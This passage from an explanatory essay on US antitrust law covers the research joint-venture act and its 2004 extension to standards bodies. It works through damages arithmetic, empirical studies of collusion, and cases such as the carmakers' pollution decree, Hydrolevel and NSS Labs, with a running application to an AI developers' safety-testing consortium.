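| (8) | Any agreement or other conduct to restrict or require a member's participation in any other activity, alone or with others | Terms reasonably required to carry out the venture's purpose, except where paragraphs (2), (3) and (6) set their own rules |

Some of the act's exclusions have exceptions. Members may exchange sensitive commercial information if the venture reasonably requires it. They may restrict one another's outside research only to prevent someone from misappropriating the venture's secrets. But restrictions on what members sell, or on what they produce outside the venture, remain excluded even if members prove that the venture would fail without them.

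Three battery makers that jointly test a new type of cell, for example, can share cost figures if the test plan depends on them, and can forbid members to use the venture's designs in a rival project. But if the tests reveal a fire risk in batteries already on sale, and the three agree to withdraw those batteries until someone finds a remedy, their agreement restricts the provision of a product. Paragraph (2) puts it outside the act, however serious the risk. A release hold agreed among AI developers would fall under the same paragraph.

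Ordinary antitrust law applies to conduct outside the act. Such conduct is not illegal merely because the act does not cover it, and a court may still decide to use the rule of reason. Members who make one excluded agreement should still keep their protection for everything else they do together, because the definition leaves out only the excluded activity, not the whole venture.

### The rule-of-reason guarantee

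Section 4302 bars courts from treating a person's conduct "in making or performing a contract to carry out a joint venture" as illegal per se under federal antitrust law or any similar state law. This protection applies even if the venture never notifies the government.

The court must consider "all relevant factors affecting competition", including effects in markets for research and development, products, processes and services. It must also consider worldwide capacity where appropriate, which helps American firms that face strong foreign rivals. All of these factors concern competition, so the act does not remove the obstacle that the engineers met in *Professional Engineers*. Wright noted in 1986 that lawyers were asking whether a court could count benefits unrelated to competition, and he cited the engineers' case as a reason for doubt.

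The conference report told courts to watch for four kinds of harm: ventures that include too many of the firms able to do the research, exclusion of rivals that need access, agreements to slow innovation, and collusion that spreads to prices or output. It suggested that a venture would rarely include too many firms if four or five others of equal size could still form. William Baxter, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, put the safe share at 15 to 20 percent of the research market.

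Larger ventures can still be lawful if the research needs their scale. In 1985 the Justice Department cleared a $6 million research venture among the only four American manufacturers of centrifugal pumps. An independent contractor would run the work. The members agreed to send only directors who had no responsibility for prices or marketing, and those directors would keep records of their meetings and telephone calls. A consortium of four AI developers could adopt all these precautions for joint testing.

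### Notice to both agencies

To qualify for single damages, the members of a venture, or one member acting for all of them, must file a written notification under section 4305. It must go to the Attorney General and the FTC at the same time, within 90 days after the members sign their agreement. The notification must name the parties and describe the venture's nature and objectives. If the venture will produce something, the notification must also give each party's nationality and the identity and nationality of anyone who controls a party.

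Either agency then has 30 days to publish a notice in the Federal Register that identifies the members and describes their planned work in general terms. The members see the notice first and may withdraw the notification before publication, but then they give up single damages. The protection begins on the day of publication, or when the 30 days end if neither agency has published, so the agencies cannot block it by doing nothing.

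Neither the FTC nor the Justice Department approves or rejects the venture, though both remain free to investigate it. Wright describes their handling of notifications as purely ministerial, and the act does not allow judicial review of it. Apart from the published notice, the material is exempt from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agencies can disclose it only in a judicial or administrative proceeding under a protective order.

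Notification requires little paperwork compared with the transcripts and open records that section 708 requires. Careless drafting can still be expensive, because the limit to single damages covers only conduct "within the scope of a notification". The conference report gave "research and development to promote the mutual interests of the parties" as an example of a description too vague to count. A narrow description protects only the work it mentions, so a venture that notifies the agencies of research on battery chemistry and later takes up charging equipment needs another notification for the new work.

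Membership changes also require notification within 90 days. Wright explains that if the members forget to report a newcomer, all of them lose the single-damages limit when the 90 days end. That could easily happen to a large consortium whose members come and go.

A company that wants the government's opinion has to ask for it separately. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. Some ventures have both filed a notification and requested a letter.

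### Single damages and their conditions

The purpose clause of the 1993 amendments, reprinted in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, calls the benefit "a single-damages limitation on civil antitrust liability". Section 4303 applies the limit to federal claims brought by private plaintiffs or by state attorneys general on behalf of their residents. It also caps damages under state antitrust laws at the actual loss, so a plaintiff cannot avoid the limit by suing under California or New York law.

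Damages are limited to single damages only if the plaintiff sued after the notification took effect, so a customer who sues before then can still claim treble damages. A defendant also loses the limit if its conduct violates an antitrust decree or order issued after October 11, 1984, in a case that challenged the same conduct as part of a joint venture.

Joint production ventures must meet two more conditions, which remain from the argument over factories, but only to qualify for the limit on damages. Under section 4306, the venture's principal production facilities must be in the United States or its territories. Every party, and everyone who controls a party, must also be a US person or come from a country whose antitrust law treats Americans in production ventures at least as favorably as its own people. A production venture with its main plant in Mexico is still judged under the rule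 of reason, and research ventures can be anywhere.

In return, section 4303 awards plaintiffs interest from the earliest date they can prove injury until judgment, unless the court finds this unjust. Ordinary treble-damages awards seldom include interest for that period.

### Legal fees

Under section 4304, a plaintiff who substantially wins recovers costs and legal fees, as in any antitrust case. Unlike ordinary antitrust law, the section also lets a defendant who substantially wins recover its costs and fees if the claim, or the way the plaintiff conducted the case, was "frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation, or in bad faith". The rule also covers claims under state antitrust law and, like the rule-of-reason guarantee, does not depend on notification.

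The original House bill would have routinely made losing plaintiffs pay the defendants' legal fees. Congress rejected that rule because it wanted private parties to keep enforcing antitrust law, and it adopted a standard the Supreme Court had developed for employment discrimination suits. Under that standard, a plaintiff who brings a serious case in good faith and loses owes the defendants nothing, but one who brings a baseless case may have to pay the legal fees of every company it sued. The court can also reduce either side's fee award for its own misconduct during the case.

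### What the act is worth in a $200 million case

Suppose four firms run a joint venture that violates the antitrust laws and costs its customers $200 million. Without the act, the court triples the loss, and the firms owe $600 million plus the customers' legal fees. If the firms filed a valid notification covering the conduct, they owe $200 million plus interest and those fees.

Simple interest at 4 percent a year for five years would add $40 million, raising the judgment to $240 million before fees. The act would then save the four firms $360 million. It would not reduce legal fees, because the customers' lawyers have to prove the same violation in either case.

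If one firm settles for $50 million before trial, the ordinary rule on settlements presumably applies, because the act has none of its own. Under that rule, federal appeals courts have generally subtracted the settlement after tripling the loss. The table leaves out interest and fees.

| | Without the act | With a valid notification |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' actual loss | $200 million | $200 million |
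| Damages before any settlement | $600 million | $200 million |
| Settlement by the first firm | $50 million | $50 million |
| Damages the other three still owe together | $550 million | $150 million |
| Most that any one of the three may have to pay | $550 million | $150 million |

The last two rows match because the act leaves joint and several liability and the rule against contribution as they were.

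The act does reduce the danger of being the last to settle. The first firm's $50 million settlement is a quarter of the $200 million actual loss. With single damages, the other three firms still owe $150 million, or $50 million each if they split it equally. Without the act, an equal split would cost each of them about $183 million. If two more firms then settle for $50 million each, the fourth owes $450 million without the act and $50 million with it. Treble damages thus push even a firm with a good defense to settle early, and detrebling removes most of that pressure. Interest complicates the sums a little, because the act does not specify whether interest runs on the full $200 million after a partial settlement.

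### What the act leaves intact

A venture that follows the notification procedure can still break the law. The Justice Department can prosecute, although the cartel conduct it usually prosecutes would normally fall outside the definition of a joint venture. Both agencies can investigate and sue to stop the conduct. Wright expected the government to become the main challenger of joint research because private plaintiffs would have less to gain.

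Private parties can seek injunctions too, and some competitors care more about delay than damages, so single damages would do little to discourage them from suing. Wright mentions Chrysler, which sued over a joint plan by General Motors and Toyota to build small cars in the United States. Chrysler won some concessions and dropped the suit one day before it announced a similar venture with Mitsubishi.

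Customers also keep their claim to full compensation, which could still ruin a small company. Section 4303 also appears to have a gap when the customer is the federal government. It limits claims under the Clayton Act's provisions for private plaintiffs and state attorneys general, but it does not mention section 4A, which lets the United States recover treble damages when it is the injured buyer. Read literally, the act would leave a company that sells to the Pentagon exposed to treble damages on those sales, even with a valid notification on file.

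## 1985 onward: What firms did with the research act, and whether it sheltered collusion

Companies began filing notices of joint ventures under the research act soon after it passed, but never in large numbers. The economist Albert Link started a database of the Federal Register notices in 1985 with a grant from the National Science Foundation. His *Collaborative R&D and the National Research Joint Venture Database* (2021) counts 1,046 ventures from 1985 through 2012. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics* record another 152 initial filings in fiscal years 2015 to 2024. Together the two counts total about 1,200 ventures, excluding January 2013 through September 2014, which neither covers. The department's *Antitrust Division Historic Workload Statistics* describe the figures published in 2024 as final, so there may be no later official count.

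Filings rose almost every year until 1995 and have mostly declined since. *Collaborative R&D*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts 575 ventures through 1994, most of them working on production processes. *Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2010) counts 785 through 1999. The difference between the totals gives only a rough trend, because different researchers compiled them.

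| Period | New ventures | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1994 | 575 | 58 |
| 1995–1999 | about 210 | 42 |
| 2000–2012 | about 260 | 20 |
| Fiscal 2015–2024 | 152 | 15 |

The decline after 1995 has at least two possible explanations that don't involve collusion. American high-technology firms had recovered much of the ground they lost in the 1980s, so they had less reason to collaborate. Funding also fell sharply for the Advanced Technology Program, through which the Commerce Department subsidized joint research. A third explanation, which would suggest that some ventures sheltered collusion, is that tougher cartel enforcement made them less attractive. One of the main studies of collusion tests this explanation.

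Oil, computer and telephone companies used the act heavily. Duso and colleagues report that Chevron, Amoco, Exxon and Texaco each took part in more than 70 ventures, and that IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Apple each joined more than 20. Sovinsky reports in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (2022) that nearly 40 percent of telecommunications firms belonged to at least one venture with a direct competitor.

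### Limits of the filing data

The notices record when a venture starts and who joins it, but companies do not have to report when it ends, so the notices do not show how many ventures are active. Sovinsky had to assume that each one ended in the year its last new member joined. Small firms are also underrepresented because they are less likely to face an antitrust suit and so have less reason to file. Some of the earliest notices probably describe cooperation that had begun informally before 1984.

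The bigger problem is that a filing does not show whether the act made any difference. Companies that had already decided to work together would still file, since filing costs little and reduces the damages they might owe. To find out, Link surveyed participants in 117 ventures, about one in nine of those in his database, and asked what they would have done without a joint venture. He separates projects that would have gone ahead without the act from those that would not. The answers are better than nothing, but managers had to imagine a different law, often years after the decision.

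### Did research ventures help members collude?

Economists have suggested several ways joint research could help competitors fix prices. It gives them a lawful reason to meet. Sharing a technology makes their costs more alike, which makes it easier to agree on a price. And if one member undercuts the others, they can punish it by denying it access to assets they own together.

Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty to fixing computer memory prices and paid more than $732 million in fines, while Micron escaped prosecution by cooperating. Sovinsky notes that these companies had also worked together in research ventures. The overlap is suggestive, but large firms in a concentrated industry often collaborate on research and also fix prices, so it does not show that the research led to the price fixing.

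In 1990, an appeals court ruled that states suing a group of oil companies had enough evidence to go to trial. Duso and colleagues cite that decision when they write that six oil companies in research ventures were found guilty of sharing price information. The court did not find the companies guilty, so the example is weaker evidence of collusion than their description suggests.

#### The market-share test

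Since collusion is usually secret, Duso and colleagues looked for its effect on market shares. Suppose five firms each sell 20 units. Three of them form a venture, use it to collude, and cut their sales to 15 units each to raise the price. The other two respond to the higher price by selling 22 each. The three members' combined share falls from 60 percent to 51 percent. If the venture had only lowered their costs, they would have sold more and their share would have risen. A falling share therefore suggests that the effect of collusion outweighed that of any cost savings.

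The researchers matched 1,013 participants in the filed ventures to financial data on public companies from 1986 to 1999, and compared them with companies in the same industries that had joined no venture. Companies that join ventures tend to be larger and more inventive, so the researchers used past patents and company size to help separate the effect of joining from the traits that lead companies to join. They also controlled for each company's earlier market share and research spending.

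They then counted how many direct competitors each firm met through all its ventures combined. Chevron, for example, met at most 5 of its 31 competitors in any single venture but 9 across all of them. The table shows the estimated change in a firm's market share over three years.

| Participation | Change in percentage points | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| Any venture | +0.2 | None |
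| Ventures without competitors | +3.4 | 5 percent level |
| At least one venture with a competitor | −0.2 | None |
| Small network of competitors | +0.4 | None |
| Medium network of competitors | −0.9 | 10 percent level |
| Large network of competitors | −2.8 | 5 percent level |

Firms in large networks met 39 percent of their competitors on average. They held about 16 percent of their markets, so a loss of 2.8 percentage points of market share is substantial. Large networks of firms that did not compete gained share, which makes it less likely that the loss occurred only because large networks are hard to manage.

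Duso and colleagues estimate that collusion starts to dominate when a firm's ventures connect it to more than 18 percent of its competitors. Of the 678 firms that had joined ventures with competitors, 198 exceeded that threshold at some point. In electronic computers, 16 of 34 firms were above it in 1991. The other suspect industries include engines and turbines, special industry machinery, soap and cosmetics, steel, railroads, cable television and petroleum refining. The suspect industries had large networks, but the study did not establish collusion in each of them separately. A member of a four-developer AI consortium would exceed 18 percent unless it had at least 17 competitors, though a threshold estimated from older industries may not apply to AI.

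The test uses no price data, and its industry categories are so broad that an eastern and a western railroad count as competitors even if no customer could choose between them. It also cannot detect collusion in a venture whose cost savings are large enough to keep its members' market shares up.

#### The leniency test

Sovinsky instead used a change in cartel enforcement to test whether research ventures sheltered collusion. In 1993 the Justice Department made leniency automatic for the first company to confess to a cartel before an investigation began, and extended the protection to its executives. In 1994 it let individuals apply on their own. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The new policy made cartels riskier, because any member might confess, but didn't change the value of shared research. Sovinsky reasoned that if fewer firms joined research ventures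 afterward, some had probably been joining partly to collude.

She combined filings from 1986 to 2001 with company data to estimate how likely a firm was to join each venture open to it. After the change, that probability fell by an average of 41 percent among computer and semiconductor makers, 34 percent among telecommunications firms and 33 percent among petroleum refiners. In an earlier version, Sovinsky and Helland estimated an average drop of 30 percent. Within the computer industry, the probability fell most, by 57 to 90 percent, among makers of memory chips and microprocessors, the part of the industry with the price-fixing convictions.

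These percentages are large partly because the starting probabilities were small. A typical computer or electronics manufacturer had about a 1 percent chance of joining any given venture, and the policy reduced it by about 0.3 percentage points. The petroleum results are less reliable because the data leave out the large state-owned producers and many of the estimates are not statistically significant.

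The study's main weakness is that the leniency policy applied to every firm at once, so anything else that discouraged joint research in the mid-1990s, such as the cuts to federal subsidies, could produce a similar drop. Sovinsky's best reply is that in most of the computer markets, and among ventures doing telecommunications research, the drop was larger where the members had more combined market power. Collusion would explain that pattern better than subsidy cuts would, but long-distance telephone companies did not fit it. Telecommunications firms also reacted to the 1993 change, while computer and petroleum firms reacted only after 1994, and the study reports each industry's results from the date its firms responded. Using a single date for all three would have been a stricter test. In the study's favor, Congress extended the act to production in 1993, which should have increased filings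 and made a decline harder to find.

Other evidence also suggests that joint research can help firms collude. In a laboratory experiment by the economist Sigrid Suetens, published in 2008, cooperation on research made it easier for participants to collude on prices. *On the Stability of Research Joint Ventures* (Seldeslachts, 2012) reports that large ventures in concentrated industries last longer, and treats this as a sign of possible collusion. Longevity alone is weak evidence of collusion, since a venture may also last because its research is good.

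The studies make it likely that some research ventures among competitors helped their members collude. They don't show that the act caused the collusion, because both main studies use the filings as a convenient list of ventures and neither compares them with similar ventures that never filed. The act excludes price-fixing agreements from its protection, so members who make one still face treble damages even if they have filed. The act could do harm indirectly, by encouraging competitors to meet more often.

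### Evidence of benefits

The clearest benefits appear in ventures between firms that do not compete. Duso and colleagues found that members of these ventures spent more on research and gained market share, as one would expect if the ventures made them more efficient. The estimated market share gain of 3.4 points is imprecise, with a standard error of about 2 points. For ventures among competitors, the average effect on market share was close to zero. Some of those ventures may have been productive and others collusive, with the two effects canceling out.

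Changes in research spending are hard to interpret. The best-known consortium of the period was Sematech, which fourteen American chip makers formed in 1987 with government money. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that it led its members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. The cut was a saving if the members had been duplicating one another's experiments, but if they had been trying different approaches, the industry may have lost some of them. AI testing would raise the same ambiguity, since a shared test costs less than four separate ones but may miss a danger that one of the four would have revealed.

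Competition between members can also limit what a venture achieves. Adams and Link studied projects under the Advanced Technology Program and found that joint ventures suffered delays in bringing results to market and lost intellectual property. Partners did the research together but sold anything based on it separately, to avoid sharing the revenue. Competition might hinder safety research less, because much of it doesn't lead to a product members would want to keep to themselves.

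### The carmakers' pollution research

In the early 1950s, as smog in Los Angeles worsened, the carmakers began the joint research on pollution controls that led to the 1969 consent decree. They worked through their trade group, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, and in 1955 agreed to share the resulting patents without royalties. The agreement meant that no company could gain an advantage by solving the problem first, even though it looked like responsible cooperation.

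In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors in federal court in Los Angeles (*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*). The government alleged that since 1953 they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls and in buying patents from outside inventors. It said they had agreed that none would install a device until all were ready.

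Carmakers had fitted a simple device that recirculates crankcase fumes to their 1961 models in California. In its complaint, the government alleged that they could have fitted it nationwide on 1962 models but agreed to wait until 1963. It also alleged that in 1964 they agreed to tell California officials that exhaust controls would be impossible before the 1967 models. That summer California approved devices made by independent companies, and the carmakers then said they could fit exhaust controls to their 1966 models after all.

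The sudden change of schedule is suspicious, but it doesn't prove an agreement. A carmaker acting alone might have found a way to move faster once it faced buying a rival's device. Each carmaker also had its own reason to go slowly, because the devices did not help it sell cars.

No court decided which account was right, because the companies settled in September 1969, before trial. They denied the charges and admitted no wrongdoing. Several local governments objected to the settlement because they wanted the evidence heard in public, but the judge approved the consent decree in October. The decree forbade the companies to obstruct the technology, required them to license existing patents royalty-free, and restricted their joint statements to regulators about emission standards. The government never proved that the companies had agreed to delay anything, or that cleaner cars would have arrived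 sooner without the joint program.

The settlement also left private plaintiffs to prove the conspiracy themselves, because a consent decree entered before any testimony does not count as evidence of a violation in later suits. Farmers who said smog had damaged their crops sued for treble damages. In 1973 a federal appeals court held that they could not recover, because they were not in the part of the economy where the alleged conspiracy had harmed competition. People injured by an AI model might face the same obstacle if they alleged that developers had conspired to delay a safeguard.

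The research act would not have protected an agreement on when to install the devices, because it excludes agreements that restrict what members sell. Joint research with no such agreement would be eligible for protection, even if it progressed slowly. A safety consortium could reduce the risk by letting every member adopt safeguards early and pursue its own research. An agreement to wait until all four members were ready would resemble what the government alleged against the carmakers.

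### Few court decisions

Courts have rarely applied the research act. The Supreme Court has never interpreted it, and no reported appeals court decision appears to have reduced a damages award under it. Courts have usually been able to decide joint venture cases under ordinary antitrust law. In *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006), gasoline retailers challenged the prices set by a venture between Texaco and Shell. The Supreme Court held, without needing the act, that a lawful joint venture's pricing of its own products was not illegal per se.

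*Princo v. International Trade Commission* (2010) came closer to the act's subject, joint research. Philips and Sony had worked together on recordable compact discs, and Princo, a disc maker, accused them of agreeing to keep a competing technology off the market. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, cited the act to support the general rule that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason. It did not have to decide how the act's notification procedure or exclusions work.

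Lawyers may be reluctant to rely on a statute with so little case law. Dougherty observed in *Antitrust Advantages to Joint Ventures under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act* (1999) that practitioners often ignore a new legal tool in favor of familiar ones, and that the tool's limits remain uncertain until courts have applied it repeatedly. This still fairly describes the act more than 25 years later.

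The uncertainty would matter to an AI consortium because its members and a plaintiff could easily disagree about what the act covers. For example, the members might notify the agencies of "joint testing of models for dangerous cyber abilities". During the tests, they might exchange reports on attacks against models already on sale, and those reports might reveal how many customers each model has. A court would have to decide whether the exchange fell within the notification and whether the customer numbers were reasonably required for the research. The members would have little precedent to go on, and if they lost on either point, they could owe treble damages for that exchange.

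The lack of cases does not necessarily mean the act has failed. Courts had never condemned joint research before 1984 either, and single damages may have persuaded some plaintiffs not to sue. A cautious consortium would still want guidance, but the usual alternative, a business review letter, has become hard to get. The Justice Department completed seven business reviews in fiscal 2021 and none in the following three years.

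## 2004 to 2019: Protection for standards bodies and its limits

Engineers from competing companies do much of the work at organizations that write technical standards. If one of them manipulates a standard to hurt a rival, the organization may have to pay antitrust damages. In 2004 Congress extended the research act's benefits to these organizations through the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act (SDOAA), but the companies that take part in their work remained exposed to treble damages.

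### How a boiler code hurt a competitor

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) made the danger to standards bodies clear. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit with more than 90,000 members, published a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. The code required every heating boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 it lost an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, to Hydrolevel, a newer company. Hydrolevel's device waited briefly before cutting off the fuel, so that surging water would not trigger it by mistake.

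John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and the two helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. They worded it to get a negative answer. ASME's staff forwarded the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply and labeled it unofficial, which meant he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. A full-time ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery.

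The reply warned that a delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level. But a device mounted high enough in the boiler could include a delay and still cut off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. ASME later told Hydrolevel in a letter that the code did not prohibit delays, but customers stayed wary. An internal ASME investigation found that everyone had acted properly. James's part in the original letter became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued within months, and before the trial it sold everything it owned except the lawsuit for salvage value.

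The Court held ASME liable because Hardin had "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders could reasonably believe he spoke for the organization. ASME had argued that it should be liable only if it had approved his conduct or he had meant to benefit it. The majority answered that requiring approval would reward ASME for knowing as little as possible about its volunteers. It described standards bodies as potentially "rife with opportunities for anticompetitive activity" and said that only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent abuse.

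Justice Powell's dissent explains why the decision alarmed standards bodies. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000, and Hardin's employer, an insurance company, settled for $75,000. The trial court then entered a judgment of about $7.5 million against ASME, which had gained nothing from the scheme. An appeals court found the damages excessive and ordered them recalculated, but ASME still risked paying far more than McDonnell & Miller, which had started the trouble. ASME also received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and Powell doubted that any association could police all its volunteers. The majority had some evidence for its more hopeful view, since ASME began publishing its interpretations and correcting occasional mistakes after the affair.

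The defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) was a company that had misused a standards body. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. A maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, asked the association to approve plastic as well as steel. An expert panel agreed, so the proposal needed only a simple majority at the 1980 annual meeting. The defendant, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, and its allies packed the meeting with new members recruited only to vote no, and the proposal failed.

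The steel producer had complied with the letter of the association's rules, but the Court held that this was not enough. It reasoned that a standard is likely to help competition only if the process has safeguards against members who profit from restricting competition. The Court also denied the producer the immunity companies have when they lobby a government. The 2004 act could help a defendant in ASME's position but not one in the steel producer's.

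### Who gets the protection

Since 1995 a federal law has told agencies to use privately written standards wherever practicable. In the findings attached to the 2004 act, Congress noted that private standards had replaced thousands of government ones. Government agencies are generally safe from antitrust challenges to the standards they write, but a nonprofit that wrote the same standard could be named a codefendant in a lawsuit it had little money to fight, even if it was unlikely to lose. Congress feared that this risk would lead such bodies to cut back their work. It also said that they "do not stand to benefit from any antitrust violations" in the standards process. That was true of ASME, but the manufacturer McDonnell & Miller did stand to benefit from a violation.

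The act gives a qualifying body the same three benefits that a research venture gets. The body's notification to the agencies does not have to name the participating companies.

| Benefit | Standards body | Company taking part in it | Member of a research venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed rule of reason | Yes | No | Yes |
| Single damages after notification | Yes | No | Yes |
| Legal fees after defeating a baseless claim | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

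The act withholds these benefits from participants in several places. The U.S. Congress defined a standards development organization so that the term does not include "the parties participating in the standards development organization". Section 4303(e) then provides that the limit on damages does not change the liability of a person who meets all three of these conditions:

- The person took part in the standards activity that broke the law, directly or through an employee or agent.
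- The person is not a full-time employee of the standards body.
- The person is in a line of business "likely to benefit directly" from the activity, or works for someone who is.

James and Hardin's employers would probably meet all three conditions. The ASME employee who signed the letter would not, nor would a university professor on the subcommittee with no commercial stake in boilers. Section 4303(e) seems to imply that such people can share the standards body's protection, although the main damages provision mentions only claims against the body itself.

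Under a separate construction note, the 2004 amendments do not "alter or modify the antitrust treatment under existing law" of participants, whatever test applies to the standards body. A court could therefore judge a single committee vote under the rule of reason for the standards body and under the per se rule for the companies that voted.

Suppose a rigged standard costs a manufacturer $10 million. A standards body that has filed a valid notification owes $10 million plus interest and fees, while the companies that rigged the vote owe $30 million plus fees. The manufacturer can still collect the first $10 million from the body, and under the rule against contribution in *Texas Industries*, the body has no right under antitrust law to recover that money from the companies.

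Whether interested companies can recover legal fees is less clear. Section 4304(c) denies the special fee rule to interested companies that took part in an activity "with respect to which a violation" is found. Read literally, this exclusion does not apply if the court finds no violation, so a company that defeats a frivolous suit might recover its fees. The construction note suggests otherwise, because ordinary antitrust law gives a winning defendant no such right.

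The law deliberately treats the standards body and its participants differently, which makes sense as a way to deter the people most likely to cheat but is less effective at encouraging participation. Standards bodies depend on engineers lent by companies, and a company worried about treble damages is not reassured that the organization would pay less. Competitors that want protection for themselves are better off forming a research venture, as long as their work fits the definition of one.

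### Five conditions for a standards body

An organization qualifies for protection only if it produces voluntary consensus standards through procedures that incorporate "openness, balance of interests, due process, an appeals process, and consensus". The procedures must be consistent with the February 1998 revision of Circular A-119, the White House Office of Management and Budget's policy on how federal agencies use private standards. That revision defines only one of the five conditions, consensus. A 2016 revision defines the other four, but the statute still refers to the 1998 text, so courts can treat the newer definitions only as guidance. Congress's findings describe what the conditions are meant to achieve.

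Openness means that the organization notifies everyone it knows the standard will affect and gives them a chance to participate. Baron and Larouche (2019), in *Antitrust and Balance of Interests in Standards Development*, interpret this as a meaningful opportunity at every stage, so publishing a finished draft for comment would probably not be enough. The openness requirement also makes it hard for the organization to turn companies away to keep its membership balanced.

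Balance of interests is the most disputed condition. According to the findings, no "single group of interested persons" should dominate the work. As early as 1898, the International Association for Testing Materials decided that producers and consumers should have nearly equal numbers on its technical committees. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards bodies, has traditionally held that no interest group should have more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority on any other committee.

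Baron and Larouche distinguish balance from the absence of dominance. They think balance concerns groups that buy from and sell to one another, such as the makers and users of a product. Makers may share an interest in a standard that softens competition among them at the users' expense. Dominance occurs when one company, or several acting together, controls a decision between rival technologies. *Allied Tube* was a dominance case because the steel and plastic producers were competitors. TruePosition's complaint was also about dominance. The technology company accused Ericsson and others of using a biased committee chair to keep its contributions out of a European telecommunications standard. A standards body cannot guarantee seats to the supporters of every technology, because its job is to choose between those technologies.

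The statute does not clearly adopt this reading, though it is attractive. The findings and the 2016 circular both define balance in terms of preventing domination, and under the circular a broad range of parties should also be meaningfully involved. The legal scholar Jorge Contreras argues that a body satisfies the condition if it prevents domination. A cautious organization would try to meet both standards.

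Due process gives participants the right to state a position and have the standards body consider it. They also need access to essential information about proposed and final standards, because an objection is of little use from someone who has not seen the draft.

An appeals process lets the losing side challenge a decision, but it is not sufficient by itself. The plastic conduit maker appealed to the association's board of directors in 1980, and the board refused to overturn the packed vote.

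The circular defines consensus as "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity", with a process for trying to resolve objections. The findings call for substantial agreement on all material points. A body may use a voting threshold to show that it has reached consensus, but Baron and Larouche stress that the percentage does not determine whether consensus exists. A committee that reaches 70 percent without answering a serious objection may not have reached consensus.

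Established organizations can usually meet these conditions because the circular was modeled on their practices. ANSI had accredited 286 standards developers by 2019. Baron and Larouche examined about 14,400 privately written standards that federal regulations incorporate, and found that ANSI-accredited bodies had issued at least 11,276 of them and that none came from an organization that called itself a consortium.

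Technology companies began forming consortia in the 1980s because they found the older standards bodies unsuited to complicated computing standards. A consortium can work faster if it admits only a few companies with similar aims, but it may then fail the tests of openness and balance. A consortium that fails them remains under ordinary antitrust law, which may still treat it leniently.

### Writing standards and testing against them

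The act protects "standards development activity", which covers developing, revising and interpreting a voluntary consensus standard. Congress seems to have included "interpreting" in response to *Hydrolevel*, where the abuse occurred in a letter about what an existing code meant. It is doubtful that the act would have protected ASME, because the Justice Department has argued that a body must use the required procedures for the activity in dispute, and Hardin wrote that letter without any committee review. On that view, a standards body is least likely to be protected when an insider has bypassed its procedures, even though it may need protection most then.

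The definition also includes "using such standard in conformity assessment activities". Conformity assessment means checking whether a product meets a standard, for example by testing and certifying it. A body that writes a standard for fire-resistant doors can therefore have protection when it tests doors against that standard. But the definition covers only the standards body's own actions, so a commercial laboratory that the body recommends would have no protection under this part of the act unless the laboratory also qualified as a standards body.

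Congress excluded three kinds of conduct from the definition:

- Exchanging information among competitors about costs, sales, profitability, prices, marketing or distribution, unless it is reasonably required to develop the standard or to assess conformity with it.
- Making an agreement, or engaging in other conduct, that would allocate a market with a competitor.
- Making an agreement or conspiracy that would set or restrain prices.

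This list is much shorter than the list of eight exclusions for joint ventures, and it omits agreements that restrict what a participant may sell. The omission would not help five door makers who agreed to stop selling uncertified doors, because the agreement would be their own conduct, which the act does not protect. The standards body would be protected only if it could show that the agreement was part of developing or using its standard.

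### NSS Labs and the antivirus testers

The best-known dispute about the 2004 act is *NSS Labs v. CrowdStrike*, which concerned a standard for testing software that protects computers and phones from attack. NSS Labs sold comparisons of competing products and also tested individual products privately for their vendors. It belonged to the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), founded in 2008, whose members included most of the vendors and a smaller number of testers.

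In May 2018 AMTSO adopted a standard that required testers to disclose their test plans to vendors in advance but did not prescribe how to carry out the tests. The standard's foreword argued that opaque or unfair tests cost vendors money they could spend on research, and that communication would make testing fairer. NSS Labs refused to follow the standard, saying that advance notice would let a vendor adjust its product to the threats in the test and leave customers with a false impression of the product's quality.

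NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in September 2018. The court's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* sets out the allegations. NSS Labs said that vendors had met in San Francisco in February 2017 and agreed that AMTSO would adopt a testing standard and that they would refuse to deal with testers who ignored it. Two days before an AMTSO meeting in May 2018, a Symantec employee emailed the members that Symantec would not work with any testing company that did not follow the standard. Other vendors allegedly made similar announcements at the meeting. NSS Labs also alleged that vendors used license terms to forbid comparative tests of their products.

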